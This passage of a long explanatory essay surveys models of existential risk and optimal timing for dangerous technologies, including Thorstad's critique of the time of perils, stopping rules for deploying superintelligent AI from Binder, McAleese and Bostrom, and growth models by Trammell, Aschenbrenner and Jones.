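Cutting the risk from 20 per cent to 0.01 per cent is a 2,000-fold reduction. Ord estimates that all natural risks together also come to about 0.01 per cent per century, so reaching that level would require people to remove almost all the danger they create themselves. That is a lot to ask, but humanity faced a risk that low before modern technology, when the only risks were natural.

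Thorstad sees no good argument for expecting risk to fall that far. People who think risk is high usually blame powerful new technologies, and future technologies will probably be more powerful. By the same reasoning, risk will rise unless people get much better at managing them.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, and Ord writes of a civilisation that could become more patient, prudent and united. Thorstad finds this too vague to support a 2,000-fold fall in risk, and he takes unity as an example. A government that cares only about its own citizens ignores the harm that a catastrophe would do to everyone else. But China and India each have more than 15 per cent of the world's people. Even a government with 5 per cent counts a twentieth of the harm, so one that cared about everyone would consider reducing risk at most 20 times as important. Unity could probably do more than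 this suggests, because it would also remove some dangers, such as nuclear war between rival states.

Thorstad sees a similar limit to patience. Citizens' assemblies and commissioners for future generations can make politics less short-sighted, but voters may reject a government that is much more patient than they are. Keeping risk low also requires cooperation between generations, which can't bargain with or punish one another. Thorstad calculates that if one generation runs a one in ten risk, some 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk to bring the average down to one in a million.

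A model by the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner gives a more precise reason for hope. In it, risk rises as people produce more consumer goods and falls as they produce more safety. As people grow richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so it makes sense for them to move workers and research into safety. Under certain conditions, risk then falls exponentially towards zero, and humanity has a real chance of lasting billions of years.

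Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils hypothesis, but he thinks it describes climate change better than engineered pandemics or dangerous AI, where the risk comes from technology itself. Safety research can also be dangerous. A system that can deflect asteroids away from the Earth can also deflect them towards it, and Ord thinks this risk would be greater than that of a natural impact. Aschenbrenner's result also requires society to divide its resources optimally. In practice, each country would like others to pay for safety, and pessimists about risk complain that the world spends far too little on it.

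Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are unlikely to strike two worlds in quick succession. But these natural risks are a tiny part of the total risk, and Thorstad doubts that a colony on Mars would survive a hostile AI or a deliberately spread disease that had killed everyone on Earth. Settlements around distant stars might have years of warning, but he expects them to take many millennia to build. If the risk of extinction is 20 per cent per century, humanity has about one chance in 70,000 of surviving the first 5,000 years.

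How much settlement helps depends on whether the same disaster can reach every colony. If ten self-sufficient colonies each had an independent 20 per cent chance of destruction in a century, the chance of losing all ten would be about one in 10 million. But if a single disaster had a 1 per cent chance of destroying every colony, founding more colonies could not reduce the risk of losing them all below 1 per cent.

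Thorstad leaves out one prominent argument, that advanced AI might end the danger by putting civilisation under the control of a single system able to manage every risk. He says it raises questions too difficult to settle in one paper. His case against a time of perils is therefore incomplete for anyone who expects AI to determine whether the danger passes.

### Is constant risk believable?

Even a low annual risk makes survival over very long periods extremely unlikely if it never falls. Muñoz Morán's work, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities published on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses one in 10,000 a year as a low risk. A commenter there noted that this leaves only about a 10^−43 chance of surviving another million years. A civilisation that had already lasted two million years in safety would still have practically no chance of reaching three million. The commenter thought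 this amounted to assuming that no advanced civilisation can last.

Part of the problem is that the model treats the risk as known. The commenter suggested treating it as constant but unknown, with every level from zero to 100 per cent per century equally likely at first. The chance of extinction is then one in two in the first century, one in three in the second if humanity survives the first, and one in n + 1 in the nth if humanity survives until then. The true risk never changes, but survival is evidence that it is low, since most high-risk civilisations die out early. After surviving 101 centuries, people should put the risk for the next one below 1 per cent.

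The chance of lasting a billion years is now about one in 10 million instead of practically zero. That removes the absurdity, but the expected length of the future is still only about 16 centuries if nothing can last beyond a billion years. Both figures depend on how much probability people initially give to very low risks, and the commenter chose equal probabilities mainly because they make the mathematics easy. Another commenter mentioned Carl Shulman's estimate of a long-run risk of one in a million per century, which would give an expected length of 100 million years.

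In his reply on the forum, Muñoz Morán agreed that risk is unlikely to stay constant for very long and welcomed models in which it keeps falling. But he had no strong intuition about which way risk would move and thought it might also rise.

If risk does fall, the speed of the fall also matters. Suppose the risk of extinction starts at 20 per cent per century. If it halves every century, humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of never dying out. If it falls by only a hundredth of its level each century, that chance is about one in 1.5 billion. The objection to assuming constant risk is convincing over millions of years, but it doesn't show that risk will fall within the next few centuries, when humanity would be most likely to die out if the decline were slow.

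### A small chance of an enormous future

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2020) asks whether people can predict their effects on the far future well enough to base decisions on them. He imagines a donor with $1 million to give. She could send it to people in extreme poverty, which would do as much good as about 3,000 years of healthy life. Or she could pay for research on pandemics, which would slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years and later spreads to other stars.

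In Tarsney's model, later events can cancel the benefit of surviving the present danger. Humanity might die out anyway, so having saved it earlier would make no further difference. Or another intelligent species might evolve or arrive from elsewhere, and would have built a civilisation even if humanity had died out. Tarsney assumes that such events are equally likely every year. He knows that risk may fall after a time of perils, but he deliberately chooses assumptions that make the case for the far future harder to make.

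Thorstad reports a later version of the model, in which the donor could instead buy 10,000 years of healthy life now. Reducing extinction risk is better if the yearly chance of a cancelling event is below 0.0135 per cent, or about 1.3 per cent per century. Tarsney assumes that settlers expand at a tenth of the speed of light. Thorstad thinks they would spend about a thousand years developing each planet before moving to a star about five light years away. At that slower speed, the yearly chance would have to be below 0.00145 per cent.

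Nobody knows the true figure, and very low values greatly affect the expected result. Tarsney concludes that the case for prioritising the far future looks robust if people simply maximise expected value. But on some plausible views of the world, the case depends on minuscule chances of astronomical rewards, which he calls "Pascalian" probabilities, after Pascal's wager.

A small chance of a very long future can account for nearly all of humanity's expected length, even if humanity will almost certainly die out fairly soon. Suppose humanity has a 1 per cent chance of lasting a billion years and otherwise faces a constant 20 per cent risk of extinction per century. The 1 per cent chance adds 10 million years to the expected length, while the other 99 per cent adds only about four centuries.

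A 1 per cent chance is not minuscule, and people often insure against less likely disasters. But a single donor's chance of securing a long future is far smaller. If her grant has a one in a billion chance of preventing extinction this century, and humanity would then have a 1 per cent chance of lasting a billion years, she has one chance in 100 billion of securing that future. If 8 billion people were alive throughout, her grant would be worth 80 million years of life in expectation, although it will almost certainly achieve nothing. A society that cut this century's risk by a percentage point would have one chance in 10,000 of securing the same future. Someone who refuses to act on the donor's odds could still reasonably act on the society's.

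The value of removing the present risk also depends on how large that risk is in the world where humanity could last a billion years. If the risk there is 20 per cent this century, removing it raises humanity's expected future from 10 million years to 12.5 million. But a world that is safe later may be one whose people are already careful. If its risk this century is only 1 per cent, removing it adds about 100,000 years instead of 2.5 million.

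## How long should a cautious society wait?

A break-even delay sets an upper limit on waiting but doesn't determine when a society should stop. Someone who would wait 10 million years for one more percentage point of survival would much rather get it in ten years. As work on safety continues, each extra year usually adds less safety, and eventually the gain is smaller than the risk of waiting that year.

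### Risks that accumulate and risks that come once

Some dangers last for as long as a society remains vulnerable to them. A nuclear war or an asteroid impact could happen in any year, so the total background risk grows with time. Other dangers arise when somebody takes a particular step, such as deploying a powerful new technology, and end once the step has succeeded. Following Bostrom, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) calls the first kind state risk and the second step risk, which is also known as transition risk.

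Waiting gives people time to make a dangerous step safer, but it exposes them to background risk for longer. The choice is hardest when the step would remove much of that background risk. Engineering the climate, for example, might end the danger from global warming or cause a catastrophe of its own. Most models of the problem concern superintelligent AI, meaning a system far more capable than people in almost every field. Such a system could help people prevent wars and pandemics if it did what they intended, but its arrival might also destroy humanity.

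### The stopping rule

Suppose a step would carry a risk P of catastrophe if a society took it now, and safety work cuts P by a proportion k each year. The earlier discount rate, δ, combined two reasons for giving later years less weight: the background hazard rate, h, which is the chance per year that the future ends while the society waits, and the society's rate of pure time preference, ρ.

If the step succeeds, the society reaches a future worth V, which is so valuable that the years before the step hardly matter. The expected value of taking the step after t years is then:

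(1 − P) × V × e^(−(h + ρ)t)

Another year of waiting raises the chance of success, 1 − P, by about kP. The proportional gain is kP / (1 − P), which is the q of the earlier formulas for a single year's work. The same year reduces the expected value of everything after the step by a proportion h + ρ. The society should therefore wait until:

kP / (1 − P) = h + ρ

Solving for P gives the level of risk at which it should act, (h + ρ) / (k + h + ρ).

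V multiplies both the gain and the loss, so it cancels. Any risk that continues after the step is part of V and cancels too, unless waiting changes it. If the future ends on a fixed date T years away, each year of waiting also uses up about 1/T of the time left, which adds about 1/T to the right-hand side. With a substantial time preference, this term is close to zero because the years near a distant end have almost no weight.

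If the step has a 10 per cent risk and safety work cuts the remaining risk at a continuous rate of 10 per cent a year, the first year of waiting brings a proportional gain of about 1.1 per cent. The table gives the best length of wait for a very long future.

| Background hazard per year | Pure time preference per year | Risk at which to act | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | None | 1 per cent | 23 years |
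| 1 per cent | None | 9.1 per cent | 1 year |
| 0.1 per cent | 3 per cent | 24 per cent | None |

In the last row, the society would accept a risk of up to 24 per cent, so it has no reason to wait when the risk is 10 per cent. Most economists would consider a time preference of 3 per cent high, but the answer is the same for any rate above about 1 per cent.

The next table follows the case in the first row and shows what happens if the society waits too briefly or too long.

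| Wait | Risk of the step | Chance of surviving the wait | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 per cent | 100 per cent | 90.0 per cent |
| 10 years | 3.7 per cent | 99.0 per cent | 95.4 per cent |
| 23 years | 1.0 per cent | 97.7 per cent | 96.7 per cent |
| 50 years | 0.07 per cent | 95.1 per cent | 95.1 per cent |
| 100 years | 0.0005 per cent | 90.5 per cent | 90.5 per cent |

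Waiting a century is still slightly better than not waiting, so it would pass a break-even test. But the society would give up nearly everything it could have gained by waiting only 23 years.

### Why a longer future hardly lengthens the wait

Length matters most when there is no background risk or time preference. In the same example, the best wait is then about 23 years for a future of 1,000 years, 92 years for a future of a million, and 161 years for a future of a billion. The best wait thus grows sevenfold when the future becomes a million times as long. After 161 years, the risk has fallen to about one in 100 million, so waiting longer would remove almost no risk.

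With a background hazard of 0.1 per cent, the best waits are 16, 23 and 23 years. Once the future is long enough to make 1/T negligible, extra length doesn't change the best wait. It then depends on how fast the step becomes safer, compared with how fast background risk and time preference reduce the value of reaching that future.

The initial risk of the step affects how long the society should wait, but not the level of risk at which it should act. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the society should still act once it has fallen to 1 per cent, which will take 39 years.

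Faster safety progress doesn't always mean a shorter wait. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, finds in a related model that very fast and very slow progress both favour acting early. The stopping rule gives the same pattern for a step with a 10 per cent risk and a background hazard of 0.1 per cent:

| Yearly fall in the risk of the step | Best wait | Risk when the society acts |
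|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent (halving each year) | 6 years | 0.2 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 23 years | 1 per cent |
| 3 per cent | 38 years | 3.2 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 10 years | 9.1 per cent |
| 0.9 per cent or less | None | 10 per cent |

The society waits longest when progress is moderate. If progress is fast, it soon has the safety it wants, and if progress is very slow, waiting adds too little safety to make up for the background risk.

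### Binder's model and its assumptions

Damon Binder proposed a version of this rule in 2021 for deciding when to deploy superintelligent AI. As Bostrom summarises it, the best time is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. Safety improvement here means growth in the chance of success, so without time preference or a fixed end, the condition is kP / (1 − P) = h. If safety progress is 10 per cent a year and the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, the best time to deploy under Binder's rule is also when the risk is about 1 per cent.

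Binder assumes that humanity can build the system whenever it chooses. He notes that the possibility of failed attempts makes no difference if little is lost when an attempt fails. He treats all successful outcomes as equally good, and as valuable enough that the value of anything before deployment can be ignored. He also leaves out futures with suffering on an enormous scale. In his worked example, background risk stays constant and deployment risk falls exponentially.

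Binder was surprised by how easily the model could justify a risk of a few per cent. He adds that the people in charge may care more about their own survival, or their country's, than about humanity's. A government that feared nuclear war might assume a background risk closer to 1 per cent a year. It would then deploy the system at a risk of about 9 per cent, even though humanity would do better to keep waiting.

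The model also has the extreme implication that, if background risk never falls below some positive level, a society should at some point take even a very dangerous step, because it will die out if it waits for ever. Suppose the step has a 90 per cent risk that nobody can reduce, and the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year. Waiting for ever gives the society about 1,000 more years on average. If success would be worth a billion years at today's level, a 10 per cent chance of it is worth 100 million years, so the gamble looks worthwhile.

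But if success would be worth only 5,000 years at today's level, the gamble is worth 500 years and the society should refuse it. The size of the future cancels out of the timing rule only because the rule leaves out the value of the years spent waiting. That size can still determine whether the society should take a step that will never become safer. The argument for the gamble also assumes that nothing else could reduce the background risk.

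### How much risk does a year of waiting add?

McAleese tried to quantify this comparison for AI in 2022. He guessed that superintelligent AI would have a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe if somebody created it that year, and that research on making such systems do what people intend would reduce the risk by one percentage point a year, which would solve the problem in about 50 years.

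He used Ord's estimates for background risk, including a one in 1,000 chance per century for each of nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. Adding natural disasters and pandemics brings the total to about 0.003 per cent a year, less than a three-hundredth of the yearly gain in safety. He thought people could delay for 1,000 years without adding much risk if these were the only other dangers.

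Ord also estimates the risks from engineered pandemics and from future technologies other than AI, which add up to about 8 per cent this century. McAleese treats these as further steps, which people might take more safely with the help of a well-behaved superintelligent system. Spread evenly over the century, these risks add nearly 0.09 per cent a year, which is almost 30 times McAleese's background figure but still far below one percentage point.

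The comparison is uncertain because McAleese hopes only that his guess about safety progress is right to within a factor of ten. If progress were ten times slower, the first year's gain would be only about twice the risk it added. A dangerous technology may also arrive suddenly, so its risk could be concentrated in a few years. He concludes that a delay reduces total risk if the other step risks are relatively low or falling, but may increase it if they are higher than the risk from AI or still rising. He doubts that a delay of hundreds of years would be wise.

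A society can also change what happens while it waits. McAleese recommends slowing other dangerous technologies as well as AI and speeding up protective ones, a policy known as differential technological development. If a society delayed only AI, it might face several other dangerous technologies without AI's help and still face the risk from AI afterwards.

### When growth makes society safer

The stopping rule takes background risk as given, but economic growth may change that risk. In *Existential risk and growth*, Aschenbrenner (2020) set out the model that Thorstad discussed, in which risk rises and then falls as a society grows richer, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. He later reworked the model with the economist Philip Trammell.

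*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with a case in which the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. Each level adds to the total risk its yearly risk multiplied by the number of years spent there. A society that faces a risk of 0.2 per cent a year for 100 years has about an 82 per cent chance of surviving. If it passes through the same technologies in 50 years, its chance is about 90 per cent.

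Faster progress may raise next year's risk by bringing a more dangerous technology forward. But as long as the society eventually becomes safe, faster progress lowers the total risk, because people spend less time at each dangerous level of technology. If the society never becomes safe enough, catastrophe is certain at any speed, unless a lasting acceleration makes the total risk finite. In this model, permanent stagnation eventually destroys the society because the yearly risk stays constant. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returned the world to 1924. The yearly risk might fall at first, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

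This simple case gives no reason to expect safety. Their fuller model therefore lets a planner give up some consumption to reduce risk:

yearly risk = constant × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology, which also sets how much people could consume, and x is the share of that amount they do consume. They give up the rest to fund safety measures or avoid dangerous products. A positive α means that new technology raises risk if policy stays the same. The model also requires β to be greater than α, so that a society can become safer by keeping consumption constant and spending all further growth on safety. Otherwise, it could survive only by letting consumption fall towards zero.

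Survival then depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Trammell and Aschenbrenner measure this with γ, which plays the same role as η in the earlier discounting formula. If γ is above 1, the benefit of extra consumption shrinks so fast that a richer society keeps moving resources into safety, and it has a positive chance of surviving for ever. If γ is 1 or less, the society is certain to destroy itself eventually. They use a γ of 1.5, a central estimate in economics.

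The planner in their illustration has no special concern for the distant future and discounts the future at 2 per cent a year. Technology grows by 2 per cent a year, and today's risk is 0.1 per cent a year. The risk rises for about 25 years and then falls, eventually by only 0.4 per cent of its level each year. The society's chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65 per cent. A sudden ten-year advance in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because the society would skip the background risk of those ten years.

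### What the growth model requires

The 2024 paper presents these results as a reason to welcome broad technological progress, but not to leave dangerous technologies unregulated. Much of the benefit of growth in the model comes from society adopting strict safety policy sooner. The model also assumes that all technologies speed up together, but supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens might reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

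Another example in the paper shows how acceleration could be disastrous. Suppose that protective policies improve with time, whatever happens to technology, and offset more of its danger each year. If technology advances slowly enough, the total risk stays finite and the society may survive. If it advances much faster, the danger grows faster than the policies can offset it, and catastrophe becomes certain.

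This case is closer to the stopping rule, in which the step becomes less dangerous as people spend more years working on safety. If safety comes mainly from wealth and technology, a general slow-down delays it, but if it comes from research or institutions that improve at their own pace, a slow-down gives them time to catch up. Neither model can show which is true of a particular danger.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their new version meets Thorstad's objection to the earlier one, because risk in the new model depends directly on technology. The model still relies on a planner who makes sensible trade-offs. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum post about Aschenbrenner's first draft, pointed out that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept in the 2024 paper that bad policy could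 reduce or reverse the benefits of faster growth, but argue that the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting.

The result is also less clear when the danger comes from developing technologies instead of living with them. Doubling the pace of development halves the dangerous period, so if it also doubles the yearly risk, the total risk stays the same. The total risk rises if the yearly risk more than doubles and falls if it less than doubles.

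Good policy can make speed helpful in more cases, because one safety measure may protect against several dangers. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases, for example, covers many biological experiments at no extra cost. But each laboratory needs its own safety equipment, and the authors acknowledge that their model gives too much weight to shared protection.

If existing technology is perfectly safe, the safest policy is to stop developing anything new. In the latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) criticise earlier work for assuming that existing technology is safe in this way. They find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and could easily be high. Their explanation, quoted in 2PM's business commentary *Strategy* (2026), is that when faster experimentation raises risk more than proportionally, the safest growth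 rate has an upper limit but stays positive as long as existing technology poses any risk.

2PM goes too far in concluding from this that slowing down usually makes catastrophe more likely. The safest growth rate could be above zero but still below the present one. The result also concerns lasting growth in all technology, so it does not show that a few years' pause before one dangerous step would be a mistake. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, an online essay, is more careful. It agrees that standing still isn't automatically safe, but says people can reasonably disagree about whether stopping or continuing is more dangerous in a given case.

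### When waiting stops helping

A delay reduces the risk of a step only if somebody uses the time to make the step safer. If nobody does, k is zero and each year of delay only adds background risk. Bostrom warns that badly designed regulation could have this effect by making researchers fill in forms instead of working on the real dangers.

The timing of a pause also matters, because safety work may progress faster at some times than at others. Bostrom expects the fastest progress just after a powerful AI system exists but before anyone deploys it widely, when researchers can test the actual system. The easiest problems would soon run out. Suppose the risk starts at 10 per cent, halves each year for two years, and then falls by only 2 per cent a year. With a background hazard of 0.1 per cent, the society should stop waiting after two years, when the risk is 2.5 per cent.

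The rule needs more care if people expect a burst of progress later, because waiting one more year may gain too little today even though a longer wait would be worthwhile. Someone applying the rule must therefore consider the whole path of future risk, not stop at the first year in which the two sides are equal.

Background risk may rise during the wait. Bostrom thinks this could happen as AI approaches human abilities, for example if specialised systems help more people to make biological weapons. If people in the original example know that the background risk will jump from 0.1 to 1 per cent a year in five years, they should wait until then and act at a risk of about 6 per cent, instead of waiting 23 years for a risk of 1 per cent. A medical or political breakthrough that made the wait safer would be a reason to extend it.

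Waiting also risks letting somebody less careful take the step first. In the original example, suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that a rival acts first, with a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe. The chance of success is 90 per cent if the society acts now, but 70 per cent if the rival acts. Over a year of waiting, the threat therefore lowers the future's expected value by about 1.1 per cent (5 per cent of 20/90). That loss cancels the whole benefit of the first year's safety work, even before we count background risk. If the rival would be more careful than the society, the chance that it acts first is a reason to wait.

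Tan, in *The Suicide Region*, notes that standard investment theory predicts delay when a decision is highly uncertain, yet the United States and China are accelerating their investment in AI while acknowledging that it might cause a global catastrophe. He attributes this to a contest in which each side fears that the other will act first. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a similar problem among companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human abilities. Above a critical market size, the companies keep racing even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Binding commitments, limits on resources or a cautious public competitor can sometimes improve the outcome.

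A pause can itself create less careful rivals. Bostrom lists several ways this might happen:

- Development might continue in secret or move to less scrupulous countries.
- An exemption for national security might move it into military programmes with less public oversight.
- Computers might keep improving during the pause, so that progress is sudden and more dangerous once it ends.

McAleese adds that cheaper hardware would let more organisations build a superintelligent system, including some without the money for a safety team. He suggests that slowing hardware progress as well could keep the number of builders small without shortening the time for safety research.

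## What if only people who exist anyway count?

If a society waits 23 years to make a dangerous step safer, many of the people alive at the start will die before society takes it. Someone who counts everyone equally will see little loss, because later people can enjoy the better future instead. On a person-affecting view, later people's gains can't make up for those deaths, so the length that counts is mainly that of present people's lives.

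### Forty years instead of a billion

At the end of *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom considered the person-affecting view, on which extinction is bad for the people it kills but the loss of future generations doesn't make it worse. He estimated that sudden extinction would take an average of 40 years from each of the six billion or so people then alive. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would therefore be worth about five months of life to each of them, however long humanity could have lasted. Bostrom thought preventing extinction would then be roughly as important as reducing poverty, hunger and disease, which is very important but doesn't outrank everything else.

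If only people who will exist anyway count, almost all future people are excluded. Bostrom explains in a note that any action with a large effect on the future also changes who is born, since different sperm will fertilise different eggs. A delay would mostly lead to different people being born, so it would make hardly any of them better or worse off.

The conclusion changes if people alive today might live long enough to enjoy the better future. Forecasts of technology have such a poor record that Bostrom thought it unreasonable to put the chance of this below about 1 per cent. He acknowledged that extra wealth does little for people who are already rich, but advanced technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, and he saw no clear point at which these would stop being valuable. A 1 per cent chance of living for a billion years adds 10 million years to a person's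 life expectancy, far more than the 40 years that extinction would take away.

But people benefit only if they are alive when the technology arrives. According to Bostrom, if speed and safety conflict, a total utilitarian should choose safety, but a person-affecting utilitarian must balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

### A gamble on a longer life

In his 2026 working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom calculates this balance for superintelligent AI. He adopts the person-affecting view for the analysis and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

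In his simplest model, people can launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, they have an average of 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at a healthy 20-year-old's level, about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − risk of failure) × 1,400 is more than 40, so the risk of failure must be below about 97 per cent.

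If a successful launch also changes the quality of life, the highest acceptable risk is:

1 − (present quality × present years left) / (later quality × later years left)

The table compares Bostrom's main case with one in which success extends life to only 60 years.

| Quality of life after success | Highest acceptable risk if people then live 60 years | If they then live 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
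| Same as now | 33 per cent | 97.1 per cent |
| Twice as good | 67 per cent | 98.6 per cent |
| Ten times as good | 93 per cent | 99.7 per cent |

Doubling the quality of life doubles the acceptable risk if people gain only 20 years, but hardly changes it if they gain more than a thousand. Similarly, extra years make little difference if quality improves greatly. If life became ten times as good but lasted no longer, the acceptable risk would be 90 per cent, and another 20 years of life would raise it only to 93. A large enough gain in either length or quality brings the acceptable risk close to 100 per cent, so improving the other can't raise it much further.

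These limits compare launching now only with never launching. A society that can make the launch safer may do much better by waiting.

### How long should present people wait?

In Bostrom's timing model, 2.5 per cent of people die each year before the launch, which gives them an average of 40 years. Safety work meanwhile reduces the risk of the launch by a fixed proportion each year. People should launch once the risk has fallen to:

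(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. This resembles the general stopping rule, except that ordinary deaths now count as part of the danger of waiting. The table gives the best waiting times from Bostrom's formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 5 per cent | 20 per cent | 50 per cent | 80 per cent | 95 per cent |
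|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 69 per cent | None | None | None | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10 per cent | 19 per cent | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 15 years |
| 50 per cent | 3.4 per cent | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |

Most of the waits are short, and some of the acceptable risks are extremely high. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by only 1 per cent a year, people should launch at once. An even chance of living 1,400 years gives them a life expectancy of 700 years, and waiting a year would add more danger from ordinary causes than it would remove from the launch.

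The assumed death rate makes these waits too short. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8 per cent of a population of 8 billion. The model's rate is three times as high because it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today are young enough to be unlikely to die in the next few years.

The same condition for launching applies if we use the death rate people face at the time. At a death rate of 0.8 per cent, people who face a launch risk of 20 per cent, falling by 10 per cent a year, should wait about 11 years, until the risk is about 6 per cent. Bostrom's constant rate gives a wait of only eight months. The correct wait is somewhat below 11 years, because people's death rates will rise as they age, but it is much longer than eight months.

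Bostrom also considers the case where medicine improves without superintelligence. If people expected death rates from ageing to fall by 90 per cent within five years, they could wait 50 years and lose fewer lives than they would in ten years at today's rates. Their future would then be long enough to justify much more caution.

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once a powerful system exists, so in his more detailed models the best choice is often to pause at that point for a few months to a few years. Reaching that point sooner can be worthwhile even if people then pause. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If researchers can test the system, they should decide when to launch as results come in, launching early if the tests keep going well and waiting longer if they keep going badly.

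### When discounting favours waiting

Pure time preference has a surprising effect in Bostrom's model. The table is for a launch risk that starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year.

| Quality of life after success | Best wait without discounting | Best wait with a discount rate of 3 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| Twice as good | 9.2 years | 6.7 years |
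| Ten times as good | 9.1 years | 4.1 years |
| A thousand times as good | 9.1 years | 3.6 years |

If life after a successful launch is no better than life today, success mainly adds years in the distant future, while failure takes away the years just ahead. Discounting reduces the value of the distant years most, so it favours waiting. But if success would make life much better at once, waiting delays that improvement, which matters more to impatient people, so discounting favours an earlier launch. In this example, discounting switches from favouring waiting to favouring an earlier launch when later life is about 1.2 times as good as life today.

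The effect of quality also levels off. With discounting, making later life twice as good shortens the best wait by more than four years, but raising it from ten times to a thousand times as good shortens the wait by only six months. When later life is that good, the years before the launch hardly matter in comparison, so the value of the better life cancels out, as in the general stopping rule.

Extra length also has a limited effect. One reader objected online that Bostrom's 1,400 years were arbitrary and that a million years would favour an immediate launch in all but extreme cases. A million years would raise the limit in the now-or-never model to 99.996 per cent. But without discounting or any gain in quality, it would shorten the best wait in this example only from 9.4 to 9.1 years.

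These calculations treat a life of 1,400 years as 35 times as valuable as one of 40. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, so he also considers people for whom each extra year adds less value than the one before. With a typical estimate of this effect from health economics and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the best wait when later life is twice as good rises from 6.7 to about 8.4 years. This supports more caution, but not waits of centuries.

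### More wealth or more years?

Bostrom chooses how much better life becomes without saying where the improvement comes from. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, considers one possible source, economic growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year, compared with about 2 per cent in the United States over the past 150 years. Each year of using it also carries a 1 or 2 per cent risk of extinction, figures Jones says he made up for illustration. A society must decide how long to use the AI before switching it off, after which income stays at its new level.

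Using the AI for another year raises consumption by a proportion g but brings a chance δ of losing every life. Suppose that a year of life is worth v times a year's consumption. The society should then continue until:

v = g / δ

The size of the population and the discount rate cancel, because they multiply the value of both growth and survival. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, while average consumption in Jones's calculation is about $40,000, so v is about 6. If the yearly risk is 1 per cent, g/δ is 10 and the society should use the AI until v has risen to 10. If the risk is 2 per cent, g/δ is 5, which is already below v, so the society should never switch the AI on.

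The time v takes to reach 10 depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The table shows Jones's results for a yearly risk of 1 per cent.

| γ | Consumption compared with today's | Years of using the AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times as high | 40 | 33 per cent |
| 2 | 1.57 times as high | 4.5 | 4 per cent |
| 3 | 1.27 times as high | 2.4 | 2 per cent |

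When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, so growth never stops being valuable. When γ is 2 or more, wellbeing has a ceiling. On the scale Jones uses, an average American's wellbeing is 6 and the ceiling is 7 if γ is 2, so even infinite consumption would raise wellbeing by only a sixth. That gain would justify a single risk of at most 14 per cent if consumption would otherwise stay at today's level for ever, and a smaller risk if the economy would have grown anyway.

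Bostrom's assumption that life becomes twice or ten times as good therefore requires improvements beyond what wealth can bring, such as much better health or new kinds of experience. If people only became richer, later life would be at most 1.17 times as good, and discounting would still favour a later launch in the last example.

Unlike faster growth, lower mortality is "in the same units" as existential risk, as Jones puts it, because both concern whether people are alive. In his richer model, a society with a γ of 2 or 3 would accept a risk of about 2 per cent or less to raise growth to 10 per cent. If AI also halved death rates, even a society with a γ of 3 would accept a risk of about 25 per cent.

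A simple calculation gives a figure of the same size. Suppose people have a 1 per cent chance of dying each year and discount their future at 1 per cent a year. The rest of their lives is then worth 50 undiscounted years. Halving the death rate raises this to about 67 years, which justifies a risk of up to 25 per cent of losing everything.

Among present people, poorer people also have more reason to accept risk for the sake of growth, so no single limit on risk suits everyone. If γ is 2, a year of life for someone with half the average American consumption is worth 2.5 times their yearly consumption, so 10 per cent growth would justify a risk of up to 4 per cent a year. For someone with twice the average consumption, the limit is below 0.8 per cent.

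In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a forum post about Jones's work, Tom Houlden (2024) adds 2 per cent growth without AI and lets the risk build up over time. Faster growth is then worth less, because people will become richer even without AI. In the case that changes most, the best length of time to use AI falls from 37 to 15 years.

Houlden also asks whether a six-month pause would be worthwhile if it cut the yearly risk of using AI from 1 per cent to 0.95 or 0.9 per cent. In most of his cases it would not, because the pause delays the benefits of growth. The effect on the value of the future ranges from a loss of roughly 0.4 per cent to a gain of 3.27 per cent. A pause is most worthwhile when wellbeing keeps rising with consumption and the discount rate is low. A longer pause can be best if safety improves fast enough, and in two of his cases the best pauses last 5 and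 13 years. In August 2025 he corrected an error in his code that had hidden some cases where pausing was worthwhile.

### Buying safety without waiting

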